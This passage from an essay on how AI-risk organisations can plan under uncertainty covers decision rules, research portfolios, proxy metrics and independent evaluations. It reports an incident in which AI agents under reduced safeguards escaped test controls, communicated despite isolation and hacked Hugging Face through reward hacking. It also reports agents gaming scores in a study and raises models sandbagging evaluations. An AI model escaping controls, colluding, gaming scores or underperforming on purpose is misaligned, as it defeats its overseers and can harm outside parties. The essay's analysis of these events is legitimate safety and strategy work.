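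The 17% may be too low. If all five assumptions depend on AI improving gradually, for instance, they may hold or fail together, and the joint probability could be as high as 70%. Yudkowsky himself has warned against splitting an event into many steps and giving each a modest probability, while forgetting that success at one step makes the next more likely or that another route may lead to the same result. His warning also applies to the one-in-sixteen chance calculated earlier for MIRI's policy plan.

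Where the 70% comes from matters more than independence. A planner who needs an assumption has a reason to find it plausible. In 2024, Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, described some informal exercises on this. He used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules of each level by pushing words around. Players normally experiment as they go, but Arnold asked people to write a complete plan before their first move and give a probability for each step.

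He began with three junior alignment researchers, one at a time. Each of them decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and failed. Each then tried a second and a third assumption, gave them much the same probability, and failed both times, though one researcher eventually went down to 60%. If the estimates had been accurate, about six of the nine attempts should have succeeded. Nine failures would have had a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000 if the attempts were independent, but repeated attempts by the same person at the same level are not.

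Three people playing a game provide very little evidence about AI research. Arnold had no control group, and game designers build puzzles to defeat the obvious plan. A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One solved the level with the first plan, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third gave each of three attempts about an even chance and was surprised by how unexpected the mistakes were. The exercises do suggest an easy precaution, which is to have someone estimate how likely an assumption is to be true before they know that a plan depends on it.

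Arnold takes seriously both the view that humanity gets only one critical try and the view that hardly anyone solves a remote, complex problem without feedback. He wants researchers to keep experimenting by building test problems that resemble the final one more closely, and also to practise planning where feedback is scarce.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days working at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*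 (2026). A Spanish summary of their findings, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

A pessimist can point out that hundreds of AI agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had asked for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The attack also lasted several days, which makes it relevant to Hubinger's worry about systems that pursue goals over long periods. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons for alignment that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

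An optimist can reply that the cause, reward hacking, was familiar. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, and the same report calls this a common problem in training and testing. People could reconstruct what the agents had done, so this was misbehaviour of the kind Hubinger puts at the easy end of his scale. But an easy problem can still cause a disaster if nobody deals with it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The incident may be better evidence about how carefully developers work than about how hard alignment is. That could be a reason for an outside organisation to work on standards and inspection rather than new techniques.

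A month later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a more encouraging result. Teams of Claude agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one processor, looked at the scores and tried again. A separate program rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

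According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, a Claude model worked for about 60 hours on an early version of a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

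The agents also beat ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven faults for which the humans had made proposals. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that using the best attempt biases the score upwards. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

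An optimist will conclude from the study that cheap, automated work can mitigate many known faults. A pessimist will notice that the agents could work only on faults for which someone already had a test. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that people cannot easily check. They also expect that harder faults may appear only when an AI system works for days, which would make each experiment much longer and cause safety to improve more slowly than capability.

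Both sides can claim such results because both can explain them fairly easily. Suppose a director starts with equal confidence in the three scenarios, and thinks the study had a 90% chance of succeeding on known faults if alignment is easy, 80% if it is moderately hard and 70% if it is nearly impossible. After a success, the director should raise the probability of the easy scenario from 33% to 38% and lower that of the hardest to 29%. These likelihoods are invented, but anyone who thinks the hard part begins with systems cleverer than their supervisors has to choose similar numbers for all three scenarios. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* found that Leike, Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt (one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack) all expect the main difficulty to come with such systems.

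Some of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes making an AI system do its tasks reliably from ensuring that it does not pursue its own goals and take over. Progress on the first can look like a setback for the second. For example, a system that makes fewer factual mistakes is more useful, but it is also more capable if it is misaligned. The paper recommends that researchers keep the final aim separate from the proxies they measure.

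In the August study, the automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors they used to train the models, while the human participants received $150. If these results hold up, a nonprofit adds little by having its staff search for better fixes to faults that already have good tests. People may be more useful finding new faults, building tests for them and checking whether the fixes last.

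### Making difficulty a subject of research

An organisation can try to measure how difficult alignment is. In 2023 Anthropic said that finding out which difficulty scenario is true was one of its top priorities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed a more formal way to do this in a possible US government project. The project's staff would choose indicators in advance, monitor them as AI systems improved and regularly reassess whether they were on track to solve alignment in time. Continued trouble with deception or reward hacking would suggest that alignment is hard, while fixes that keep working as models grow would suggest that it is easier. If the signs were bad, the project could stop before it built anything dangerous. A nonprofit would have to persuade the people who can stop development.

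The most informative experiments are those whose results would differ between the scenarios. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive long further training on other tasks, and doing so would be more informative than getting another high score on a familiar test. Hubinger recommends "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned. Because researchers know what is wrong with these models, they can check whether their usual methods detect and remove the fault. He particularly wants to use them to study training on long tasks before the problem appears in ordinary systems. Real incidents can also provide evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record them systematically and trace the motives behind the worst ones to training conditions, preferably with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work.

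These measurements take time that staff could spend on safety techniques, so they are worth doing only if they might change someone's decision. Decision theorists call this the value of information. Before an experiment, a director could write down that if the standard methods miss most of the planted faults, two researchers will move from improving those methods to interpretability. If no result would change a decision, the organisation should spend the time on something else.

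## Decision rules when the probabilities cannot be trusted

People in an organisation may never agree on when advanced AI will arrive or how hard alignment is, but they still have to decide what the staff will do next year. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, only some of which need probabilities. Different rules can lead to opposite choices from the same facts.

Suppose a director has to choose between two strategies. Strategy A is long-term research that helps only if AI arrives late. Strategy B improves safety techniques for current models, which helps most if AI arrives early. The strategies resemble the two projects compared earlier, but the payoffs are new. They are made-up numbers in arbitrary units, chosen to show how the rules can disagree.

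| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0 | 8 |
| Strategy B | 5 | 2 |

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

*Expected value* weights each payoff by its probability. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, A has an expected value of 8(1 − *p*), and B has 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. B has the higher expected value when *p* is above 6/11, or about 55%.

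If "early" means before October 2041, the forecasts compared earlier fall on both sides of that line, and Ord's is almost exactly on it.

*Maximin* needs no probabilities. The director picks the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. A could yield 0 and B never yields less than 2, so the director picks B.

*Minimax regret* also requires no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields in a given future and the best that any available choice would have yielded in that future. If AI arrives early, A has a regret of 5 and B has none. If it arrives late, A has none and B has a regret of 6. The director picks A because its maximum regret is smaller. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), a paper on medical decisions, prefers this rule because it compares each outcome with what was achievable in the same situation. Under maximin, only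 the worst outcome counts, even if no other choice would have done much better.

The director may also be able to divide the staff. With a share *x* of them working on A, the regret is 5*x* if AI arrives early and 6(1 − *x*) if it arrives late. These are equal when *x* is 6/11, so putting about 55% of the staff on A cuts the worst regret from 5 to about 2.7. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general formula, in which B's share is A's largest regret divided by the sum of A's and B's largest regrets, or 5/11 here.

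A maximin director would also divide the staff, with about 27% on A. This raises the guaranteed payoff to 3.6, from 2 with B alone, because the two strategies do badly in different futures. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) finds that when either of two options might be better, minimax regret always leads to a mixture, while maximin does so only in some cases.

### Where each rule goes wrong

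An expected value calculation treats guessed probabilities the same as measured ones. A director should choose A if the estimate is 50% and B if it is 60%, but few people could defend one estimate over the other. It's more honest to state the break-even probability and say whether the true probability seems more likely to be above or below it.

Maximin has the opposite fault, because it makes the director ignore evidence. A director who learned that early arrival had only a 1% chance would still choose B, even if A's payoff in the late future were 8,000. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out the same problem in medicine, where a planner who follows maximin ignores the results of a clinical trial.

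Worst-case reasoning also has defenders in AI safety. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that it is better to ignore a research programme that would have worked than to pursue one that unexpectedly fails. In his view, the first mistake only delays the benefits of safe AI, while the second could cause a catastrophe. This is convincing if developers will wait for a safe method, but if they will build advanced AI anyway, ignoring a method that works could be just as disastrous.

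A well-known objection to minimax regret, raised by the statistician Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that adding an option can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes Strategy C, a crash programme that yields 7 if AI arrives early and 0 if it arrives late. The largest regrets are now 7 for A, 6 for B and 8 for C, so the director switches from A to B, although their payoffs have not changed. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that consistency of this kind is not a virtue in itself. But without it, a colleague who prefers B can manipulate the director into choosing it by proposing C.

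Lempert and colleagues list other faults in the rule, including that it can give too much weight to unlikely disasters. They also describe *relative regret*, which divides the regret by the best payoff available in that future. A's relative regret is 100% if AI arrives early, because it achieves nothing when 5 was possible. B's is 75% if AI arrives late. The director should therefore choose B under relative regret, whereas ordinary regret favours A.

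All of the rules depend on the futures and payoffs in the table. If the director adds a future in which AI arrives next year and neither strategy helps, both have a worst payoff of 0 and maximin no longer favours either. If the director adds a future in which B makes a dangerous product easier to sell, giving B a payoff of −1 and A a payoff of 0, maximin favours A. Minimax regret would favour B if B's early payoff were 7 instead of 5. Nobody can measure these payoffs, so a rule that doesn't use probabilities may rest on guesses as much as one that does.

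### Robust decision making

Lempert and colleagues developed *robust decision making* partly to deal with these problems. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. Such a strategy may not be the best in any single future.

Analysts start by listing the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the possible relationships between actions and results, and the measures different people would use to judge those results. A computer model combines these into a large set of scenarios, each pairing one strategy with one set of assumptions about the world. The analysts calculate the regret in each scenario, pick a strategy that looks promising and search for futures in which it fails. If they find any, they change the strategy and search again.

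Their example was environmental policy for the twenty-first century. They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which tracks the economy, population and environment in a rich North and a poorer South. Their version has 43 inputs. They used four measures of success that reflected different values. One included only income and lifespan in the North, while another included income, lifespan and the environment worldwide.

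They first tried 16 fixed policies for reducing the pollution caused by each unit of economic output, and each policy failed badly in at least one future. One, called Slight Speed-Up, raised the annual rate of reduction by one percentage point. Across a map of 121 futures, it did well by the measure for the North alone, but by the worldwide measure it failed badly wherever the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A more ambitious policy, Crash Effort, did well in those futures but was an expensive overreaction in others, where the problem would largely have gone away without it.

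The analysts then designed policies that change as information arrives. Their best candidate, Safety Valve, set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, within a limit on costs. It did well in nearly all the futures, although a further search found exceptions.

They used probabilities only at this last stage. They calculated how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be for another policy to be better, rather than estimating how likely those futures were. Decision-makers could then argue about a few probabilities that mattered to the choice.

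An AI-risk organisation could do the same by starting with B, watching for agreed signs that AI will arrive late, and moving staff to A if they appear. Suppose this adaptive strategy yields 4 if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late. Its largest regret is then only 2. It also has the highest expected value of the three strategies for any chance of early arrival between 33% and 80%, so two people with quite different timelines could agree on it.

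These payoffs assume that the signs appear early enough for A to be finished, and moving people between fields would reduce them. If the payoffs were 3 and 4 instead, the adaptive strategy would never have the highest expected value. Its maximum regret would still be lower than that of A or B alone, but higher than that of the 55–45 split.

Few nonprofits could build a model of AI development that everyone would accept as a source of scenarios. Lempert and colleagues warn that their method is most likely to go wrong when the scenarios are not varied enough. A small organisation could still use the main idea by listing a dozen futures and assigning one colleague to find those in which the plan fails.

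Lempert and colleagues say robustness is for people who want to balance possible gains against possible losses. People who find the present situation intolerable may care more about the few futures in which a large gain is possible. Someone who agrees with MIRI that present policies will probably lead to catastrophe is in a similar position, and has little reason to choose a strategy because it does fairly well in most futures.

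Policy writers often use "low-regret" in a looser sense. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five conditions for measures to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. One is that each measure must have low costs or clear benefits even if such automation and its risks prove unlikely. This limits what governments would lose by preparing for a danger that never arrives. But a measure could meet all five conditions and still be far too weak if the danger is real, which would also be a failure under minimax regret.

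### Portfolios for a funder, a field and one organisation

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, divides its money between causes that it cannot confidently compare. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) gives the example that some people think a chicken has essentially no moral significance compared with a human, while others think it has at least 1 to 10% as much. He calls a set of highly debatable beliefs like these a worldview. The funder sets aside substantial sums for each of several worldviews, rather than giving everything to the causes favoured by the most convincing one.

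Investors usually diversify to make their returns less variable, but Open Philanthropy mainly has other reasons. It aims to be risk-neutral, because a charity that achieves nothing does not suffer as a bankrupt investor does. But if it doesn't know which worldview is right, and each extra dollar spent on one cause does less good than the last, spreading money across causes can produce the highest expected value. It also lets staff learn about several fields, which makes it easier to change course later.

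Another argument is about fairness between people with different values. Suppose they had to agree on a rule before learning which of them would get a fortune to give away. Each would risk seeing all of it go to causes they didn't care about, so they might agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on the others' causes.

A mathematical result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal, summarised in *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, also supports dividing money equally. If all the options are similarly and highly uncertain, an equal division comes close to maximising the lowest expected value that the money might have. But each option's share depends on how the director counts the options. If the director lists three versions of B alongside A, instead of one, A's share falls from half to a quarter.

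Unlike a funder with billions of dollars, a ten-person organisation is too small to use up the good opportunities in one line of research. If it splits its staff between two lines, each group of five may achieve much less than half of what ten could. Other people in the field have also already chosen what to work on. The outcome for the world depends on how the whole field divides its effort, and one organisation can often improve that division by specialising.

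Suppose that 80 people in the field work on B and 20 on A, and that doubling the number of people on either strategy produces the same gain. The best division of the field is then 50–50, but the new organisation should not split its own ten researchers evenly. The first researcher adds four times as much by joining A as by joining B, and all ten together add about 3.4 times as much.

Skills can reverse this conclusion. If the ten people are only a fifth as productive at A, perhaps because they are engineers with no training in the mathematics, they contribute as much as two good researchers and would add slightly more by joining B. Coordination also matters. If ten organisations of this size each tried to fill the gap, A would end up with 120 people and B would be the neglected strategy. Directors therefore need to know what others are planning as well as what they are doing now. A funder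 that supports many of these groups can find this out more easily.

### Learning before committing

Suppose a director gives early arrival a 50% chance and therefore chooses A, with an expected value of 4. If they could first learn the arrival date, they would choose B if arrival was early and A if it was late, raising the expected value to 6.5. The value of perfect information is therefore 2.5, and no forecast could be worth more than that to this director.

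A real study is less reliable. Suppose its result is either "early" or "late" and is correct 80% of the time, whichever is true. After an "early" result, the chance of early arrival rises to 80% and B is worth 4.4. After a "late" result, it falls to 20% and A is worth 6.4. The average is 5.4, so the study is worth 1.4.

The same study would not help a director whose initial estimate was 20%. A result of "early" would raise that estimate only to 50%, still below the break-even point of 55%, so they would choose A whatever the result.

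Learning also takes time. If waiting for the study reduces every payoff by more than about 26%, the first director should choose A immediately. This delay is one reason to learn by doing the work. The economist Charles Manski calls one version *adaptive diversification*, in which a planner first divides people between policies whose merits are unknown and then shifts them towards whichever does better. Open Philanthropy sometimes makes grants to find out what opportunities exist, which it calls "giving to learn".

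How much an organisation should explore depends on how long it can use what it finds. Suppose its present work yields 1 unit a year. A new line of research has a 20% chance of yielding 3 units a year and otherwise yields nothing, and a one-year trial shows which is true. The new line is worse on average, at 0.6 units a year. But with ten years left, the organisation can expect about 13 units if it runs the trial and then keeps the better line, compared with 10 if it never tries. With two years left, the two plans have the same expected yield, and with less time it should keep to its present work.

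Short timelines are therefore a reason to explore less. But this assumes that a trial produces a clear result, and a year of alignment theory often does not. The trial may show whether the team can do the research, but not whether the research reduces the risk.

### When even the sign of the effect is unknown

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two versions of the doubt that led Jesse Clifton to leave the Center on Long-Term Risk. One applies to almost everything people do. Crossing a road may delay a driver, change whom they meet and eventually change who is born. But nobody has a reason to expect these distant effects to be good rather than bad, or the reverse, so it seems reasonable to ignore them.

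*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. In these cases, there are specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, with no obvious way to weigh them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a plausible example from AI safety. It made models easier to steer but also helped turn them into popular products, which brought in money to build more powerful models.

Suppose a policy campaign yields 6 if it succeeds and −4 if it provokes a backlash, while doing nothing yields 0. The campaign has a positive expected value if the chance of success is above 40%. If the evidence supports anything between 30% and 60%, the expected value lies between −1 and 2. A director could pick a number in that range, but the choice might be arbitrary, and it would determine whether the campaign looks better than doing nothing.

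Under maximin, the director should do nothing, as in any case where the work might do harm. Minimax regret favours the campaign, because the largest possible regret is 4 from going ahead and 6 from holding back. The payoffs have so little support that neither result is a strong basis for the decision.

Doing nothing may not be neutral. If the organisation closes, its researchers may join AI companies and its donors may fund something else, and both could have large effects, good or bad. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* therefore treats inaction as another uncertain option that deserves only the same share as the others.

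The director could also look for versions of the work that have fewer ways to cause harm. For example, research on detecting deception in AI models could be less likely to speed up dangerous products than research that makes those models more useful. In the campaign example, learning in advance whether there would be a backlash is worth 2 units at even odds, twice the expected value of the campaign. But if each study turns up new arguments on both sides, more research may not help, and people will have to decide whether a small and uncertain advantage is enough.

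### Whether a tiny chance of success is enough

Some people argue that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction justifies the work, because the future could contain so many people. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom used a figure of 10¹⁶ future human lives, which makes cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point worth 100 million lives on average. A director might conclude that almost any chance of success is enough to justify the work.

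The argument could at most justify working on extinction risk instead of something else, and it would justify every organisation with that aim equally well, including ones with competing plans. It does not help a director choose between strategies, because multiplying every payoff in the table by 10¹⁶ leaves the break-even point between A and B at 55%.

A tiny effect is also very hard to distinguish from zero or from an equally tiny harm. In a 2011 essay on charity, Karnofsky argued that people should adjust such estimates towards what they would expect from similar projects, and adjust them more when the evidence is weaker. Suppose similar projects have effects averaging 0, with a typical spread of 1 unit. If someone estimates a new project's effect at 1,000 units, with a typical error of 1,000, the best estimate after adjustment is about 0.001 units under the usual bell-curve assumptions.

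In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a more radical reply, which is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This avoids absurd conclusions but creates others. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that anyone who refuses to pursue tiny chances of enormous prizes must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize because it is slightly less likely. A threshold can also fail when many people each make a tiny contribution. If a million voters each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, together they ignore something that matters a great deal.

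Most AI-risk organisations don't need to justify their work by appealing to extremely small probabilities. Their staff usually think the chance of catastrophe is at least several per cent, although the chance that one organisation will prevent it is much smaller. If a hundred organisations together cut the risk by one percentage point, each cuts it by about one in 10,000 on average. People buy insurance and wear seat belts because of risks of that size. It is harder to show that an organisation reduces the risk by one in 10,000 rather than not at all.

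### Would RAND's principles choose between A and B?

Sarma and colleagues set out principles for people who have to act before the forecasts agree. They advise treating the recent shift towards earlier forecasts as real evidence, while accepting that some disagreement may last until events settle it. They recommend prioritising investments that would be useful in many futures and timing each policy to suit its subject. For example, they say security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, while support for research should continue whatever people currently believe about timelines.

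They also examine the claim that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If AI arrives early, before anyone is ready, the damage may be severe and easy to see. The harm from preparing too much is harder to see, because it consists of useful work that nobody did. They warn that people who take this claim far enough can use it to justify almost any amount of spending, and suggest looking for actions that help whether or not AI arrives early.

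This advice gives mixed results for A and B. B looks better because it achieves something in both futures. Sarma and colleagues also say that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which again favours B. But they also say that governments should fund AI research steadily because research programmes take years to mature, which is a good argument for A. A government can afford both, but a ten-person nonprofit may have to choose between them.

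They want decision-makers to agree on signs that would make them reconsider. If AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automated more than half of AI research, people would need to revise plans that assume advanced AI will arrive late. But they warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable and policy hardly changed. For A and B, a director could use the signs to decide when to meet again, but someone would still have to decide at that meeting what to do.

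The principles become more useful if the director defines "reasonably well" exactly, for example as at least half of the best possible payoff in each future. By that standard, A fails if AI arrives early, because it yields 0 when 5 was possible, and B fails if AI arrives late, because it yields 2 when 8 was possible. Dividing the staff passes if between a third and a half of them work on A, so the 55–45 split that minimises regret narrowly fails. The adaptive strategy that yields 4 and 6 passes easily if the signs come early enough to act on.

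## What can be measured before the outcome is known

An adaptive strategy works only if people notice the signs in time and read them correctly. Experienced researchers often say they can tell whether a line of work is promising. How far a director should trust their judgement depends on what they have had a chance to learn from experience.

### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman documented errors in intuition, while Gary Klein studied the skill of people such as firefighters. They expected to disagree about expert judgement, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they mostly agreed. To develop sound intuitions, people need observable signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a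 fire commander soon learns whether a judgement about it was right. Stock traders lack such signs, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict how it will change.

Confidence does not make a judgment reliable when these conditions are missing. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

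AI-risk research meets the first condition poorly when the question is whether a strategy will work. Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, citing a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Whether a research programme will reduce the risk of catastrophe in 2040 depends on companies, governments and future inventions, so it is probably just as hard to predict. AI models behave more regularly in experiments, and someone who has trained hundreds of them may well sense when a training run is going wrong.

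The second condition gives a similar split. The automated researchers in the August 2026 study got a score about half an hour after starting each test, but nobody has ever had feedback on whether a technique prevented a catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern *fractionated expertise*. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. A safety researcher may be excellent at predicting the result of an experiment and no better than a newcomer at predicting whether the result will matter. Neither the researcher nor the director can easily tell which kinds of judgement the researcher is skilled at.

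A third condition is that the setting where people learn closely matches the setting where they use what they have learned. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment *kind* if the two settings match closely and *wicked* if they differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires only people with high test scores never finds out how the others would have performed. If the manager also gives the new staff excellent mentors, the mentoring will improve their performance and make the test look better than it is. A funder that supports only the researchers it rates highly gets evidence about its own judgement that is distorted in the same way.

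One of their examples is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and he was always right because his hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. AI safety may have a milder version of this problem. When leading researchers call a topic promising, it attracts students and funding, which lead to papers, so the topic seems to have fulfilled its promise even if it reduces no risk.

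The most serious mismatch is that researchers learn from AI systems whose work they can check, but will have to apply the lessons to systems whose work they cannot. More experience with checkable systems may not help, because a larger sample does not correct a systematic difference between the two kinds of system. Hogarth and colleagues recommend using simulation to build kinder learning environments, where people see many outcomes in a short time. In their experiments, simulation led participants to give quite accurate answers to probability problems that people typically get wrong. Hubinger's model organisms give similarly quick feedback, but the lessons are useful only if faults that arise naturally resemble the ones researchers plant.

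### Hidden failure

A project is a *hidden failure* if it does nothing to reduce the risk and the people doing it don't notice. They may have chosen the wrong problem, for instance by making chatbots more polite when the real danger is AI systems that deceive their operators. They may have chosen the right problem but the wrong solution, such as an interpretability method that is new and clever but cannot reveal deception. Or they may carry out a good plan badly, for instance by delivering a careful report to officials a month after the decision.

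A business can fail in the same three ways, but it usually finds out because customers stop paying. A nonprofit gets its money from donors, and the people it is trying to protect cannot tell whether it has made them safer. Its staff can see if nobody uses their work, and can then change it or promote it better. They will find it much harder to see when people use the work but it does not reduce the danger. An organisation can have plenty of readers, grants and admirers while this is happening, and may even be making things worse.

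Klein's *premortem* is a quick way to look for hidden failures. The members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. The leader reads out a reason first, which makes it easier for others to voice doubts. A director could add that the imaginary project had excellent funding and many citations. The exercise produces a list of ways to fail, but somebody still has to check whether any of them is happening.

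### Papers, praise, trainees and laws

Most organisations report how much they publish, who praises them, whom they have trained, which policies they have influenced and which companies use their work. These are proxies, measured now in place of an outcome nobody can yet observe. Each tests a different step in the theory of change, but none tests the last step, which is whether a technique or a law lowers the risk.

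Publications show whether the staff can finish work that reviewers accept, and citations show whether other researchers notice it. Both come early, so a team that has produced nothing after several years probably has a problem. But citations rise as a field grows, and researchers who need them will prefer topics on which they can write papers quickly. People may also cite a paper for reasons unrelated to safety. The number of citations to papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is weak evidence of whether the technique reduced AI risk.

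Endorsements show whether informed people find the reasoning plausible. Researchers who study expertise often rely on such opinions. Firefighters may say, for example, that a fire would have spread less under a certain captain, but they have seen that captain put out fires. Kahneman and Klein accept a consensus among colleagues only if there is evidence that it reflects actual performance, and nobody has seen a colleague prevent an AI catastrophe. Criticism may be more informative than praise, because an expert can often give a specific reason why a project will fail without knowing which project will succeed. Praise from someone who used to disagree is also stronger evidence than praise from a friend or from someone with the same funder.

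The number of people trained shows whether an organisation can attract recruits and complete their training, but not whether they later do useful work or would have done the same work anyway. *Feedback from where?*, a forum post from 2022 or earlier, accused several charities of relying on counts like this. One was 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and, according to the post, tracked advising calls and changed career plans rather than what its advisees later achieved. Several of the charities objected that the post misdescribed them. Its author later regretted some of the presentation but stood by the basic point.

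Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation used calls only as an early indicator, and had checked that they tracked the total estimated value of the career changes that followed. To estimate that value, staff interviewed the people involved in the most important changes, as well as others who could assess their work. In one year an outside party did the interviews, so that people would feel less pressure to be generous. Staff also made rough estimates for a random sample of other career changes. All this took about 5 to 10% of the team's time. These estimates are much better evidence than a count of calls, but judging how much a career change made the world safer still depended on informed opinion.

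A change in the law is closer to the final outcome than a paper or a trainee, and shows that officials were willing to act. But the law may be too weak, address the wrong danger or go unenforced. It is also hard to tell how much any one organisation contributed. If ten groups campaigned for a law, each can list it as an achievement, although it might have passed without that group. The director can ask the officials who drafted the law what they would have done without the organisation's advice, but should allow for the possibility that they overstate its influence out of politeness.

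### Adoption by AI companies and the dispute over evaluations

When a company adopts the work, it shows that developers find it usable, which is an essential step for a nonprofit. But companies most readily adopt work that improves their products, reassures their customers or costs them little. People who disagree about whether independent evaluations help all accept that companies have adopted them.

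In these evaluations, outsiders test an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, or dangerous behaviour, such as deception. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute do this work. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* calls evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy because governments need them to decide which models to restrict. Barnett and Thiergart wrote *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) at MIRI, which is sceptical of most technical safety plans, but they agree that the results can give governments shared evidence and help build support for restrictions. Other supporters add that a law requiring tests is easier to pass if somebody already knows how to do them.

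Critics reply that a bad result makes nobody safer unless someone has to act on it. They also say that evaluations wrongly put the burden of proof on outsiders, who must show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. They doubt that the evaluators are independent. Companies decide who gets access to a model and on what terms, and staff often move between the companies and the organisations that test their products. METR's chief executive told 80,000 Hours that its early work took place under confidentiality agreements and did not amount to meaningful oversight.

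Leicht, who wants evaluations to succeed, thinks alarming results can benefit the companies, because a finding that a new model can scheme or hack also advertises how capable it is. He also worries that people will get used to doing nothing about such results. When he wrote, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, no jurisdiction required a model to pass particular tests before release. Companies published worrying results and released the models anyway. If no disaster followed, opponents of regulation could cite that the next time evaluators raised an alarm.

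Supporters answer that laws now exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped get such laws passed. A code of practice under the EU law calls for outside evaluation of the models that pose the greatest risks. However, a duty to test a model is weaker than a duty to hold it back if it fails.

Reassuring results also have a technical limit. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. GPT-4 Turbo at first passed only 5% of a set of hacking tests that involved exploiting a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it passed 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A misaligned model might also deliberately do badly on an evaluation.

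Most of the dispute is about what happens after a bad result, and an organisation can record that. Before each evaluation, its staff could write down which result should delay or change the release, and afterwards note what the company did and whether the staff were free to publish. Leicht suggests that evaluations should end with a clear recommendation, anywhere from unrestricted release to no release, which would make the record easier to keep. If several results met the criteria for a delay and no company ever delayed anything, the critics would have a strong case. Counting partner companies would not show this, and might even make an organisation look better for never causing trouble.

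### How medicine and economics test a proxy

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial would take many years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer. They often measure something else sooner, such as tumour size, and call it a *surrogate endpoint*. This can lead to serious mistakes. Regulators once approved several heart drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, wrongly believing that this would reduce deaths.

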